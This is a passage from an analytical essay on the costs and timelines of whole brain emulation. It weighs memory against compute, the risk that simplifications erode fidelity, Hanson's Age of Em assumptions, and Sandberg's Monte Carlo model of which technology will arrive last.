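An operator today would save less than a factor of 10^4, however, because that figure counts only arithmetic, and the two models need almost the same amount of memory. In the earlier table of rental costs, switching from the compartment model to the simpler one cuts the price of an emulated hour from $20 million to $200,000, a factor of 100. Memory, rather than arithmetic, then determines the price. The $20 million figure is based on each H100's full advertised speed of about 10^15 FLOPS. Much of that speed comes from circuits for multiplying dense tables of numbers, which are of little use for a brain's sparse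 and irregular connections. A simulation can use only about 6.7 × 10^13 FLOPS per chip. At that speed, the compartment model would cost about $300 million an hour, and the saving would be 1,500-fold. A saving of 100- to 1,500-fold is equivalent to 8 to 13 years of the trend in the third row.

Simplifying neurons may also save less computation than the roadmap implies. Merging each neuron's compartments into about five already removes most of the computation its branches require. In the more detailed of the 2025 reference models described earlier, synapses account for 98% of the arithmetic, so replacing its neurons with the simplest available kind would save at most 2%.

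The price of running an emulation will fall more slowly once it depends mainly on memory. An emulation that costs $20,000 an hour is 333 times as expensive as a worker who earns $60 an hour. Its price would match that wage in about 11 years if it fell as fast as the peak speed of leading machines has risen, but would take about 18 years if it fell only as fast as their memory has grown.

#### Removing parts and retesting

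A working emulation would give builders a test system, which Sandberg and Bostrom expect them to lack at first. They could start two copies from the same saved state, replace a process in one with a simpler rule, and keep the change if the copies differed no more than random noise would explain. Sandberg and Bostrom stress that the simplified version doesn't have to predict every detail of the original's behaviour, as long as it reproduces what matters for the computation.

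Testing the most detailed version for a month of simulated time would cost $14.4 billion, at $20 million an hour. Builders would therefore do much of the work on small pieces of tissue. A millionth of the brain, about 86,000 neurons, would cost around $20 an hour, or under $15,000 a month.

Removing a process saves money only if it reduces the use of whichever resource sets the price. When that resource is memory, deleting synapses would save the most. Most synapses are weak and a few are very strong, so an operator might delete the weakest half, or even the weakest 90%, and keep most of the total strength. In the example, this would cut the cost from $20,000 an hour to $10,000 or $2,000. Nobody has shown that a detailed brain model would still work after this. Weak synapses can also grow stronger as the brain learns, so an emulation without them might learn new things badly even if it remembered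 its past well.

#### Special-purpose chips

Designers can build more efficient hardware once they know which model it has to run. Sandberg and Bostrom describe a simulation of a motor neuron on a reprogrammable chip that ran four times faster than real time, about ten times as fast as the equivalent software. They also cite a climate-modelling study which found that customised versions of simple, mass-produced processors would cut costs 24- to 34-fold and power use about a hundredfold. An equal saving would cut the $20,000 hourly cost to between $600 and $800. Emulation chips would probably save less unless they also made memory cheaper.

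Chip design is expensive. Sandberg and Bostrom note that interest in dedicated neural network chips peaked in the early 1990s because they had few other uses. A company would be reckless to build a chip around a brain model that might change the following year. Reprogrammable chips reduce this risk, but the largest savings from custom hardware would probably come after researchers had a working emulation and knew which calculations the chip must perform.

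#### Distillation

AI developers often train a small network to imitate a large one, which they call distillation. Emulation builders could do the same by recording an emulation's inputs and outputs and training a smaller network until it responded in the same way. The saving could be very large. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated in 2020 that matching the brain's cognitive work would take around 10^15 FLOPS, about a thousandth of what the roadmap's spiking model needs. One H100 has a peak speed of about that much and rents for $2 an hour in the worked example. But Carlsmith's estimate is for matching the brain's abilities, and a network could do that without resembling any particular person.

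How well distillation would work depends on what the builders can record. If the brain divides cleanly into regions, they could train a replacement for each region on the spikes that enter and leave it, and billions of neurons would supply training data every second. If they had to learn from outward behaviour, they would have only speech and movement, and speech carries just a few dozen bits of information per second.

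Imitating the next few seconds of someone's behaviour is also much easier than imitating how their beliefs and attachments change over years. To learn those changes, the small network might need examples of the emulation living through years of different experiences. A thousand years of such examples would cost $175 billion at $20,000 an hour, and someone would have to live through those years to produce the training data.

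Even a successful distillation might not count as keeping fidelity constant. A network trained only on behaviour would be a simulation of the person rather than an emulation. Replacing one region at a time would preserve more of the brain's structure, but each replacement could still fail in situations its training didn't cover. An employer who only wanted the work done might not care, but might also find an AI system built for the job cheaper than an imitation of a whole human mind.

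### How much *The Age of Em* depends on this path

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson requires an em's behaviour to be usefully close to that of the original brain. This is an economic standard, so an em of a lawyer could meet it by doing her job well, even if her sister noticed that something was off. But Hanson describes ems as closer to the original than this standard requires. He writes that an em has the same mental habits and styles as the person scanned. In a talk about the book, he said that people would have to convince a new em that it was one, because it would remember being the human a moment earlier.

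Hanson reaches this picture through what he describes as the book's main method, which is to assume that emulations are cheap to make and then work out what follows. In *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, Hanson (2012) told his audience that he would look only at the period after the transition, once things had settled down. His economic forecasts begin after the period in which the two paths differ, so they offer no independent evidence for either path.

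Hanson's discussion of the first ems is mostly about whom to scan. He expects the first scans to be of people at the peak of their careers, with later scans of younger people who can learn more. By the time builders have scanned 1,000 people and found 1,000 useful "tweaks" to their minds, he expects almost all wages to have fallen to within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities. In this account, ems improve through better candidates and small adjustments. Hanson doesn't describe a stage in which builders repair bad copies.

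He also assumes that early ems are opaque. In the 2012 talk he said that employers would have to treat an em as a "big opaque black box" and either use it or not. They could not take out its musical ability or merge two copies that had had different experiences. This rules out saving money by removing whole functions that a job doesn't require. *Book Review*, an essay about the book on the blog Slate Star Codex, gives the example of sleep. An em detailed enough to behave like a person would probably still need to sleep, and employers could not delete that need. They could only avoid it by letting one em rest and starting every working day from a copy of that rested state. Opacity doesn't rule out simplifying the chemistry of a synapse, because builders can compare a simpler rule with the chemistry without knowing what the synapse is for.

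Much of Hanson's book would still hold if fidelity rose slowly instead. Good, cheap ems would eventually arrive either way, and his arguments about copying and wages depend only on that. But slowly rising fidelity would weaken his suggestion that the first people scanned could gain a lasting advantage by filling many jobs early. If their copies were faulty, people scanned later could overtake them.

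If ems stayed good but expensive for a long time, they might also have to compete with other AI. Hanson assumes that other kinds of AI will be less than halfway to human abilities when ems arrive, which leaves plenty of work for ems. That assumption looked more plausible in 2016 than it does now. If AI systems can already do a job cheaply, an em has to match their price as well as a human wage, and investors have less reason to fund the years of work needed to make ems cheaper.

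Bryan Caplan, an economist who reviewed the book for Econlib (2016), complains that Hanson "only pretends to dodge philosophy of mind" and takes for granted that ems are as human as we are. His objection is about whether ems have experiences, and it would apply equally to an em that behaved exactly like the original.

### Detail that nobody has measured

The argument that builders would include too much detail rests on the assumption that they can supply it. Sandberg and Bostrom warn that detailed models often have many free parameters, which are values the modeller has to set. Including a process with the wrong values can make a model less accurate than leaving the process out. Suppose a neuromodulator raises a cell type's firing rate by 10%. If a modeller leaves it out, those cells will fire about 10% too little. If the modeller includes it but knows only that the effect lies between −20%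 and +40%, the error will typically be 17 percentage points.

To learn how a neuron changes with experience, a laboratory could grow one in a dish, stimulate it, preserve it and read out its molecules. This would cost roughly $30 to $100 per neuron, and each neuron can be read only once because the readout destroys it. A million readings might be enough if researchers can study each cell type separately, and would cost about $100 million. If the rules depend heavily on context, researchers might need a hundred million readings, which would cost $5 billion to $10 billion. The neurons also take one to three months to mature, however much money is available.

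Builders could try to calculate the values by simulating individual molecules. A group led by Thomas Bartol did this in 2025 for one chemical pathway in a single dendritic spine. Their model tracked about 1,000 molecules and had about 140 parameters, and simulating ten seconds took roughly 2,400 core-hours. Simulating that one spine in real time would take about 860,000 cores. No foreseeable computer could run a whole brain this way, so researchers would have to derive a simple rule from a few simulated spines and use it for all the others.

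If researchers simplify their models spine by spine and circuit by circuit before they build a whole brain, much of the excess detail will never get into the first emulation, and later builders could have less to remove. The roadmap's remark would still apply to processes whose importance shows only in a whole brain, such as those that regulate mood or sleep.

### A working brain and a good copy

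An emulation also needs less fidelity to work than to be a good copy of a particular brain. One that can stay awake, keep its activity in balance and learn may reproduce only what is common to its species, and scattered scanning errors could still leave gaps in its memory. The argument for constant fidelity is therefore much stronger for general mental function than for memory, unless the builders also wait for nearly perfect scans before they start.

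Cost-cutting can take traits away again. Builders can confirm that a simpler version passes their tests, but they can't test everything. The process that stabilises memories during sleep would look useless in an afternoon's test, and another process might matter only in grief or after days without rest. If each simplification had an independent 1% chance of removing a trait the tests missed, 100 simplifications would have a 63% chance of removing at least one.

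Losses too small to detect can also add up. Suppose that each of 40 simplifications shifts an emulation's level of anxiety by a twentieth of the standard deviation between people. If the shifts go in random directions, the typical total is about a third of a standard deviation, which few people would notice. If they all go the same way, the total is two standard deviations, and an average person becomes more anxious than about 98% of people. Builders who compared each version only with the one before would approve every step. To detect the total shift, they would have to compare each version with the original detailed emulation, which means storing the original and sometimes paying to run it. Storage would be cheap, because the original's state takes up about 10,000 terabytes, or roughly $110,000 worth of disks at the prices given earlier.

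Whether anyone would pay for the comparison depends on who owns the emulation. A family that wanted a grandmother back might insist on it, but a firm that rents out copies of a tax lawyer could save money by accepting losses of fidelity that didn't affect her work. In that market the first good copy might be the most faithful one ever made, with fidelity falling along with the price.

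## How the last missing technology decides between the two paths

A human emulation needs a fast enough computer, a good enough scan, and enough knowledge of neurons to turn the scan into a working model. These are unlikely to be ready at the same time. If computing comes last, builders will have a good model that is very expensive to run. If knowledge comes last, they may have cheap computers and detailed scans for decades while their models remain faulty. Katja Grace notes in her summary of Bostrom's book that the order also affects how much warning people get.

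### Three possible orders

#### Computing last

Suppose laboratories have emulated mice that remember their mazes and have scanned a human brain to the same standard. Running the human model at natural speed would take a $10 billion computer, but the programme has only $1 billion. It could wait six or seven years for prices to fall tenfold, assuming they halve every 1.95 years, the slower of the roadmap's two price trends. It could also run the model at a tenth of natural speed if its computer had enough memory, simplify the model, or look for another $9 billion.

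Simplifying would be fairly safe, because the builders could try each simplification on mice first. They would also keep the scan and the detailed model, so they could run the same person in full detail once computers were cheaper. Flawed human emulations might exist for a few years, but mostly because someone had chosen to save money.

The price of a good copy would then fall with the price of hardware. A $1 billion computer that runs constantly for five years costs about $23,000 an hour before electricity and staff, close to the $20,000 in the earlier example. A $1 million computer costs about $23 an hour, less than many workers cost. On the same trend, the price would take about 19 years to fall from the first figure to the second.

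People would also have warning before the first human emulation. A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse brain, so a programme with a fixed hardware budget would wait about 20 years between emulating a mouse and emulating a person. A sponsor could remove nearly all of that delay by raising the budget from $1 million to $1 billion as soon as the mouse emulation worked.

#### Scanning last

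If computers are cheap and models of animals already work, the first good scan of a human brain would produce a good emulation, and many copies of it could run at once. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, expects that operators might then use a few brains as templates for many emulations.

Copying also gives sponsors a reason to pay for quality. If a scan costs $10 billion and operators run a million copies, the scan costs $10,000 per copy, and spending another $2 billion on molecular labels would add only $2,000. A sponsor in a hurry might still start with an uncorrected scan, and the first copies would have gaps in memory.

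A scanning plant would be hard to hide because of its size. *Will Whole Brain Emulation Matter for the AI Transition* estimates that scanning a human brain in one year by expansion microscopy would take about 16,000 microscopes and 1,000 to 2,000 laboratory staff. Scanning it in three months would take roughly four times as many of both. The public might therefore have a few years' notice of the first emulation, but no long period of falling prices afterwards.

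The first scans would destroy the brain, which would limit the number of volunteers. A reply below Hanson's blog post *Computing Cost Floor Soon* predicts that enough people would accept this to fill an economy of emulations, so nondestructive scanning would make only a modest difference when it arrived.

#### Knowledge last

When nobody knows the right rule for how a synapse changes, a sponsor cannot buy a better emulation at any price, because a bigger computer would only run the wrong model faster. More money can pay for more experiments, but some cannot start until others have produced results. Sandberg argues in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a blog post about AI research, that 10,000 people working for one year probably cannot match 1,000 people working for ten. The same limit would apply to a study of how synapses change over months.

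Computers would keep getting cheaper while researchers looked for the missing rules. If incomplete models were useful, many people could afford to run them, and fidelity would rise as researchers filled in the rules. If incomplete models didn't work at all, there would be no human emulations until the last important discovery, and then good copies would be cheap almost immediately. That outcome fits neither path, because it skips both the flawed stage and the expensive one.

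| Last to arrive | Fidelity of the first human emulations | Price of a good copy when it arrives | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | Good, apart from deliberate savings | As high as a sponsor can afford, then falling for about 20 years | Perhaps decades, from working animal emulations |
| Scanning | Good for a few people, or with gaps in memory if the scan was rushed | Billions to set up, but cheap to run | A few years, from the construction of scanning plants |
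| Knowledge, if incomplete models are useful | Poor, then rising | Low | Years or decades of visibly flawed emulations |
| Knowledge, if incomplete models are useless | Good | Low | Possibly almost none |

Sandberg expects society to be least prepared if neuroscience comes last. After a long period without visible progress, most people might have stopped following the field by the time the breakthrough came.

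### Sandberg's simulation of the arrival date

Sandberg wrote a program to estimate when emulation might arrive and which technology would hold it up. It uses the Monte Carlo method, which means drawing random values for each uncertain quantity, calculating the result, and repeating this many times. He ran 100,000 scenarios. In each one, the program:

1. Draws the level of detail an emulation needs, centred on detailed electrophysiology and usually within about one level of it. This determines the required computation, C.
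2. Draws a hardware budget, B, between $1 million and $1 billion. A budget between $1 million and $10 million is as likely as one between $100 million and $1 billion.
3. Draws a future curve for computing power per dollar, M(t), by fitting an S-shaped curve to a random sample of historical data. Hardware is ready in the year when M(t) × B reaches C.
4. Draws a year within three decades of 2014 when serious work on scanning begins. It then adds a random number of years for scanning to succeed, from a normal distribution with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 10, making any negative numbers positive.
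5. Draws the date when neuroscience is ready, counting from the same starting year but with a standard deviation of 30 years.

The latest technology sets the arrival date:

T = max(T_hardware, T_scanning, T_neuroscience)

For example, suppose scanning is ready in 2042, hardware in 2051 and neuroscience in 2065. The first emulation then arrives in 2065, 14 years after suitable computers became available.

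Sandberg tried two sets of historical data on computing, one from Koh and Magee and an older one from the economist William Nordhaus. He also tried a version in which computing power per dollar grows exponentially without levelling off. The dates and the shares for each technology cover only the scenarios in which emulation eventually arrives.

| Hardware assumption | Median arrival | Middle half of arrivals | Hardware last | Scanning last | Neuroscience last | Hardware never good enough |
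|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-curve, Koh and Magee | 2064 | 2053–2080 | 56% | 8% | 35% | 20% |
| S-curve, Nordhaus | 2059 | 2047–2074 | 32% | 17% | 51% | 51% |
| Exponential | 2115 | 2101–2129 | Usually | Rarely | Rarely | Never |

Hardware is the main obstacle in about 65% of all scenarios with the Koh and Magee data: it never becomes good enough in 20% of them and arrives last in 56% of the remaining 80%. The same calculation with the Nordhaus data gives 67%. Switching to the Nordhaus data seems to make neuroscience the main obstacle instead, but much of that change comes from leaving out the scenarios in which hardware never becomes good enough.

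Neuroscience comes last more often than scanning largely because Sandberg gave it a wider range of dates. He warns that the results mostly combine his own guesses. He also says that neuroscience is the hardest part to estimate, because researchers cannot tell which past projects it resembles until they have learned a lot about the problem.

#### Hanson's objection to the cost floor

An S-curve levels off, so the simulation assumes that computing will eventually stop getting cheaper. Hanson's *Computing Cost Floor Soon* criticises an earlier version of the paper, which used the Nordhaus data and had costs approaching their floor by about 2040. He finds it very implausible that artificial computing would stop improving while still much more expensive than biological brains. He also objects that a fixed limit on project budgets implies an end to economic growth.

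The budget limit matters much less than the floor. If the largest budget grew by 3% a year, it would be 4.4 times as large after 50 years, but falling prices would have the same effect in only about four years at the slower trend.

Sandberg's exponential version removes the floor, so hardware always becomes good enough eventually. But the median date is half a century later, because a single exponential follows the slow long-term trend in computing and misses the faster progress after 2000. The shape of the curve therefore affects the date far more than the choice of data does. If Hanson is right that costs will keep falling, emulation would arrive late in some scenarios where it otherwise never would. In those scenarios, hardware would be the last technology to be ready, and good copies would be expensive at first.

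### Overshoot

Sandberg measures how suddenly emulations could affect the economy by asking how many of them $1 million could run on the day the first one became possible. He calls this number the overshoot:

overshoot = M(T) × $1 million ÷ C

He chose $1 million because it is roughly the price at which an emulation could compete with a human worker. When hardware comes last, M(T) × B equals C, so the overshoot is $1 million ÷ B. For his range of budgets, that is between 0.001 and 1.

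If another technology arrives d years after hardware, and the price of computing halves every h years, then

overshoot = ($1 million ÷ B) × 2^(d ÷ h)

With prices halving every 1.95 years, the results are:

| Years that hardware has been waiting | Overshoot, $1 billion budget | Overshoot, $1 million budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.035 | 35 |
| 20 | 1.2 | 1,200 |
| 40 | 1,500 | 1.5 million |

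A delay in neuroscience therefore doesn't always lead to many cheap emulations. If the first human emulation could have run on a $1 billion computer, a 20-year delay would only bring its price down to about that of a human worker. But if a $1 million computer would have been enough, the same delay would allow 1,200 emulations for the price of one. Their owners could also choose to run fewer copies much faster.

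When scanning or neuroscience comes last in Sandberg's simulation, the overshoot is most often below 1,000, but it can reach several billion or even 10^16. At 10^16, $1 million would buy more than a million emulations for every person alive. Values this large come from scenarios in which the brain turns out to be unexpectedly simple and the breakthrough comes after computers have improved for a very long time. Sandberg questions how seriously to take them.

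The simulation leaves out the price of electricity. In a separate calculation, he finds that most of the first emulations would use much more power than a biological brain, and some would use more than the world's electricity production at the time he wrote. If hardware is the last missing technology, early emulations could therefore be even more expensive than the price of their chips suggests.

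It also leaves out the supply of chips. *Will Whole Brain Emulation Matter for the AI Transition* estimates that one emulation would need about 20,000 H100-equivalent chips, and uses a forecast that the world will have 40 million by the end of 2026. All of them could run 2,000 emulations, and 1% of them could run 20. Even if someone discovered the missing rules of neuroscience tomorrow, emulations would remain scarce, and a large overshoot would become possible in practice only after years of further growth in chip production.

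### Early and gradual, or late and sudden

Four years before the simulation, Sandberg and Carl Shulman made a similar argument about AI in *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010). They examine the claim that once computing power equal to a human brain's is cheap, someone will write human-level AI software within two decades. In his blog post, Sandberg explains what would follow if the software were easy or hard to write.

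If the software is easy to write, developers will create the first human-level AI as soon as they have a powerful enough computer. That AI will take up most of the hardware they can afford, so the number of copies can grow only as fast as hardware improves. If the software is hard to write, computers will be much more powerful than necessary by the time it works, and developers can run many copies at once. Sandberg calls this spare computing power a "hardware overhang". He concludes that an early transition would be gradual and a late one sudden, and that it is hard to argue coherently for a transition that is both late and smooth.

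He argues that brain emulation builders who got stuck on neuroscience would have the same overhang as AI developers who got stuck on software. To avoid it, he suggests working harder on scanning and neuroscience now, so that hardware is the last thing missing. Emulation would then arrive sooner, but people would have more time to adjust while it was still expensive. Hanson warns that a long political delay would do the opposite.

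For brain emulation, though, a late and smooth transition is quite possible. In Sandberg's own exponential version, emulation arrives around 2115, usually with hardware arriving last and only a mild overshoot. The date is so late because emulating a brain takes a great deal of computation and computers improve slowly. A late transition could also be smooth if flawed emulations were useful, since people would have decades to get used to them before good ones appeared.

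### What a graded simulation would show

In Sandberg's simulation, an emulation either works or doesn't. Each scenario has one level of detail at which scale separation occurs. A coarser model lacks necessary functions, and a finer one is no more faithful. The simulation doesn't include the possibility of running a poorer emulation earlier, so its results can't show whether the rising-fidelity path is likely.

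A graded version could give each technology a quality between 0 and 1 and multiply them:

fidelity(t) = hardware(t) × scan(t) × knowledge(t)

It would then record the date when fidelity first becomes high enough for anyone to use an emulation and the date when fidelity becomes high enough for a good copy. The flawed stage is the period between those dates.

Suppose that by 2050 the hardware is fully adequate (1.0) and scans are nearly so (0.95). Knowledge is at 0.5 and improves by 0.02 a year. Fidelity starts at 0.475, passes 0.5 in 2051 and passes 0.9 in 2072. If emulations are useful at 0.5, people will run flawed ones for about 21 years. If emulations below 0.9 can't stay awake, the first one will arrive in 2072 and be good from the start.

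The good copy arrives in the same year on both paths, when computing is nearly 3,000 times cheaper than in 2050, so the overshoot is the same too. Only the amount of warning differs, and that depends entirely on the lowest fidelity at which someone would run an emulation. Researchers could start to estimate that threshold by degrading a working emulation of a fly or a mouse and recording which abilities disappeared.

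Multiplying the three qualities is only one possible way to measure fidelity, and it suits faults that add to one another. If a single serious fault can ruin everything else, the lowest of the three values would be a better measure.

A graded version should also include the choice of running speed and the amount of memory, which Sandberg left out. Omitting speed makes his hardware dates too late, since he notes that a project willing to run an emulation slowly could succeed earlier than his program predicts. But omitting memory may make them too early, because he assumed that computers would have enough memory many years before they were fast enough, and memory is now the tighter limit for mammalian brains.

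### Which technology looks likely to come last now

Which technology comes last depends on how much detail an emulation needs. On paper, the largest AI clusters already have enough memory and computing power to run a human brain at natural speed using the simple models with which Zanichelli and colleagues estimated hardware requirements. If such models are detailed enough, hardware is nearly ready, and scanning or knowledge will come last.

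Hardware could still be the last technology to arrive if an emulation needs more detail. On the slower of the roadmap's trends, a $1 billion computer could run its compartment model in about 2049. A model with metabolites needs a thousand times as much arithmetic, so a $1 billion computer couldn't run it until about 2068. Researchers would have several decades to improve scans and models before the hardware was ready.

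#### The shortage of data

Zanichelli and colleagues describe today's brain models as "severely data-constrained". Modellers rarely have both the wiring and the activity of the same animal.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the flow of data from neural recordings, which reflects both the number of neurons and how often researchers can measure them, has grown about a hundredfold since 2008. Peak arithmetic speed, tripling every two years, would have grown about 10,000-fold over the same period. No method can yet record every spike from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain.

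They also expect wiring maps to become feasible for larger and larger brains, while recordings of single cells continue to cover only a small part of each brain. A human brain might therefore be scanned long before anyone knows how all its cells behave. That knowledge is more likely to come last than Sandberg's main simulation suggests, unless emulation needs so much detail that the hardware is still decades away.

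A shortage of data is easier to fix with money than a shortage of ideas. Sponsors can pay for more recordings and more measurements of molecules in single cells, but very few have done so. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. *Will Whole Brain Emulation Matter for the AI Transition* puts spending on it in the low tens of millions of dollars a year, so a single $1 billion programme would be a huge increase. The slow progress so far may be due as much to the small size of the field as to the difficulty of the problem.

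#### Timelines in 2026

Asimov Press expects the first emulations of simple animals, such as fruit flies or fish larvae, could arrive within years, with mice and humans later. *Will Whole Brain Emulation Matter for the AI Transition* is more pessimistic about humans. It predicts that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, will arrive within 20 years, probably within 5 to 10. It says nobody is likely to have scanned a human brain by then.

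Sandberg's starting dates need updating too. He allowed for large-scale work on scanning to begin at any time in the 30 years after 2014. Twelve of those years have passed, and nobody has yet scanned even a whole mouse brain in enough detail to map its synapses. If every remaining year is equally likely, the average starting date moves from 2029 to 2035. Scanning and neuroscience would then be ready later on average, but the overall median may not change much because the uncertainty about hardware is so large.

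#### What AI could speed up

AI could change the order in which the technologies arrive, most obviously by taking over proofreading. AI systems could also design experiments, fit models to recordings, and find ways to simulate molecules with less computation.

Other steps would still take time. *Will Whole Brain Emulation Matter for the AI Transition* estimates that chemically preparing a human brain takes at least several weeks, however many machines are available. Growing neurons for experiments and testing the methods on mice would add months, and more if something went wrong.

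According to the post, the first human emulation would probably take at least about a year, even after AGI. Six months might be possible if nearly everything worked the first time and someone spent around $10 billion on equipment, though testing on monkeys first would take longer. In that rushed programme, physical work on scanning would probably finish last, and a few people would be scanned at great expense and then copied.

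AI would help less with long tests. To check whether an emulated mouse forms memories normally over a year, researchers need to compare it with living mice, which takes a year even if the emulation runs faster. A programme that finished its first human emulation within a year would therefore have little evidence about slow changes in mood or learning. Faster research could make flawed human emulations more likely if sponsors didn't wait for the results.

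By then, emulations would also have to compete with AI systems for chips. An emulation that needs 20,000 chips would have to be worth more to its owner than whatever AI could do with them. A family might pay for that many chips to run a relative, but an employer probably would not pay for them to run a worker.

### Several fidelities on sale at once

Customers may end up on different paths. Linssen and Koene imagine a market in which rival operators include different biological mechanisms in their emulations and charge different prices. They expect speed to be one of the most obvious selling points, and operators might also charge more for frequent backups or better protection against hackers. Customers can check an emulation's speed with a clock, but they could live with a poorly modelled neuromodulator for years without knowing what was wrong.

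Suppose computing becomes a thousand times cheaper than in the earlier table of rental costs. The simpler spiking model would then cost $20 an hour, the compartment model $20,000, and the model with metabolites $20 million. If the extra detail improves fidelity, a billionaire could have a good copy while most people could afford only a flawed one. After another thousandfold fall in prices, they could run the compartment model for $20 an hour. Most people would then have seen fidelity rise over time, while the billionaire would have had high fidelity from the start and seen only the price fall.

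Operators can sell different levels of fidelity only if they know how to produce them. If that knowledge is the last missing technology, even the richest customer gets the same faulty model as everyone else and can pay only for extras such as speed. If scanning is missing instead, better proofreading is the only upgrade that a customer who chose a cheap scan could buy later.

Customers could also be locked in, Linssen and Koene warn, because an emulation designed for one operator's specialised chips may not run on another's. Competition should push prices down, but a monopoly could keep them high. People who could afford faster and better emulations would also have an advantage in business, and could use their profits to stay ahead.

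Linssen and Koene suggest that their minimum standard for fidelity could be treated like a human right, and that the law could give emulated people ownership of the hardware they run on. A minimum standard would protect people from impairment but could also exclude many of them. In the example above, a law requiring the compartment model would raise the lowest price from $20 an hour to $20,000. At the slower trend, the price would take about 19 years to fall back to $20, and some people waiting for an emulation they could afford would die before then.
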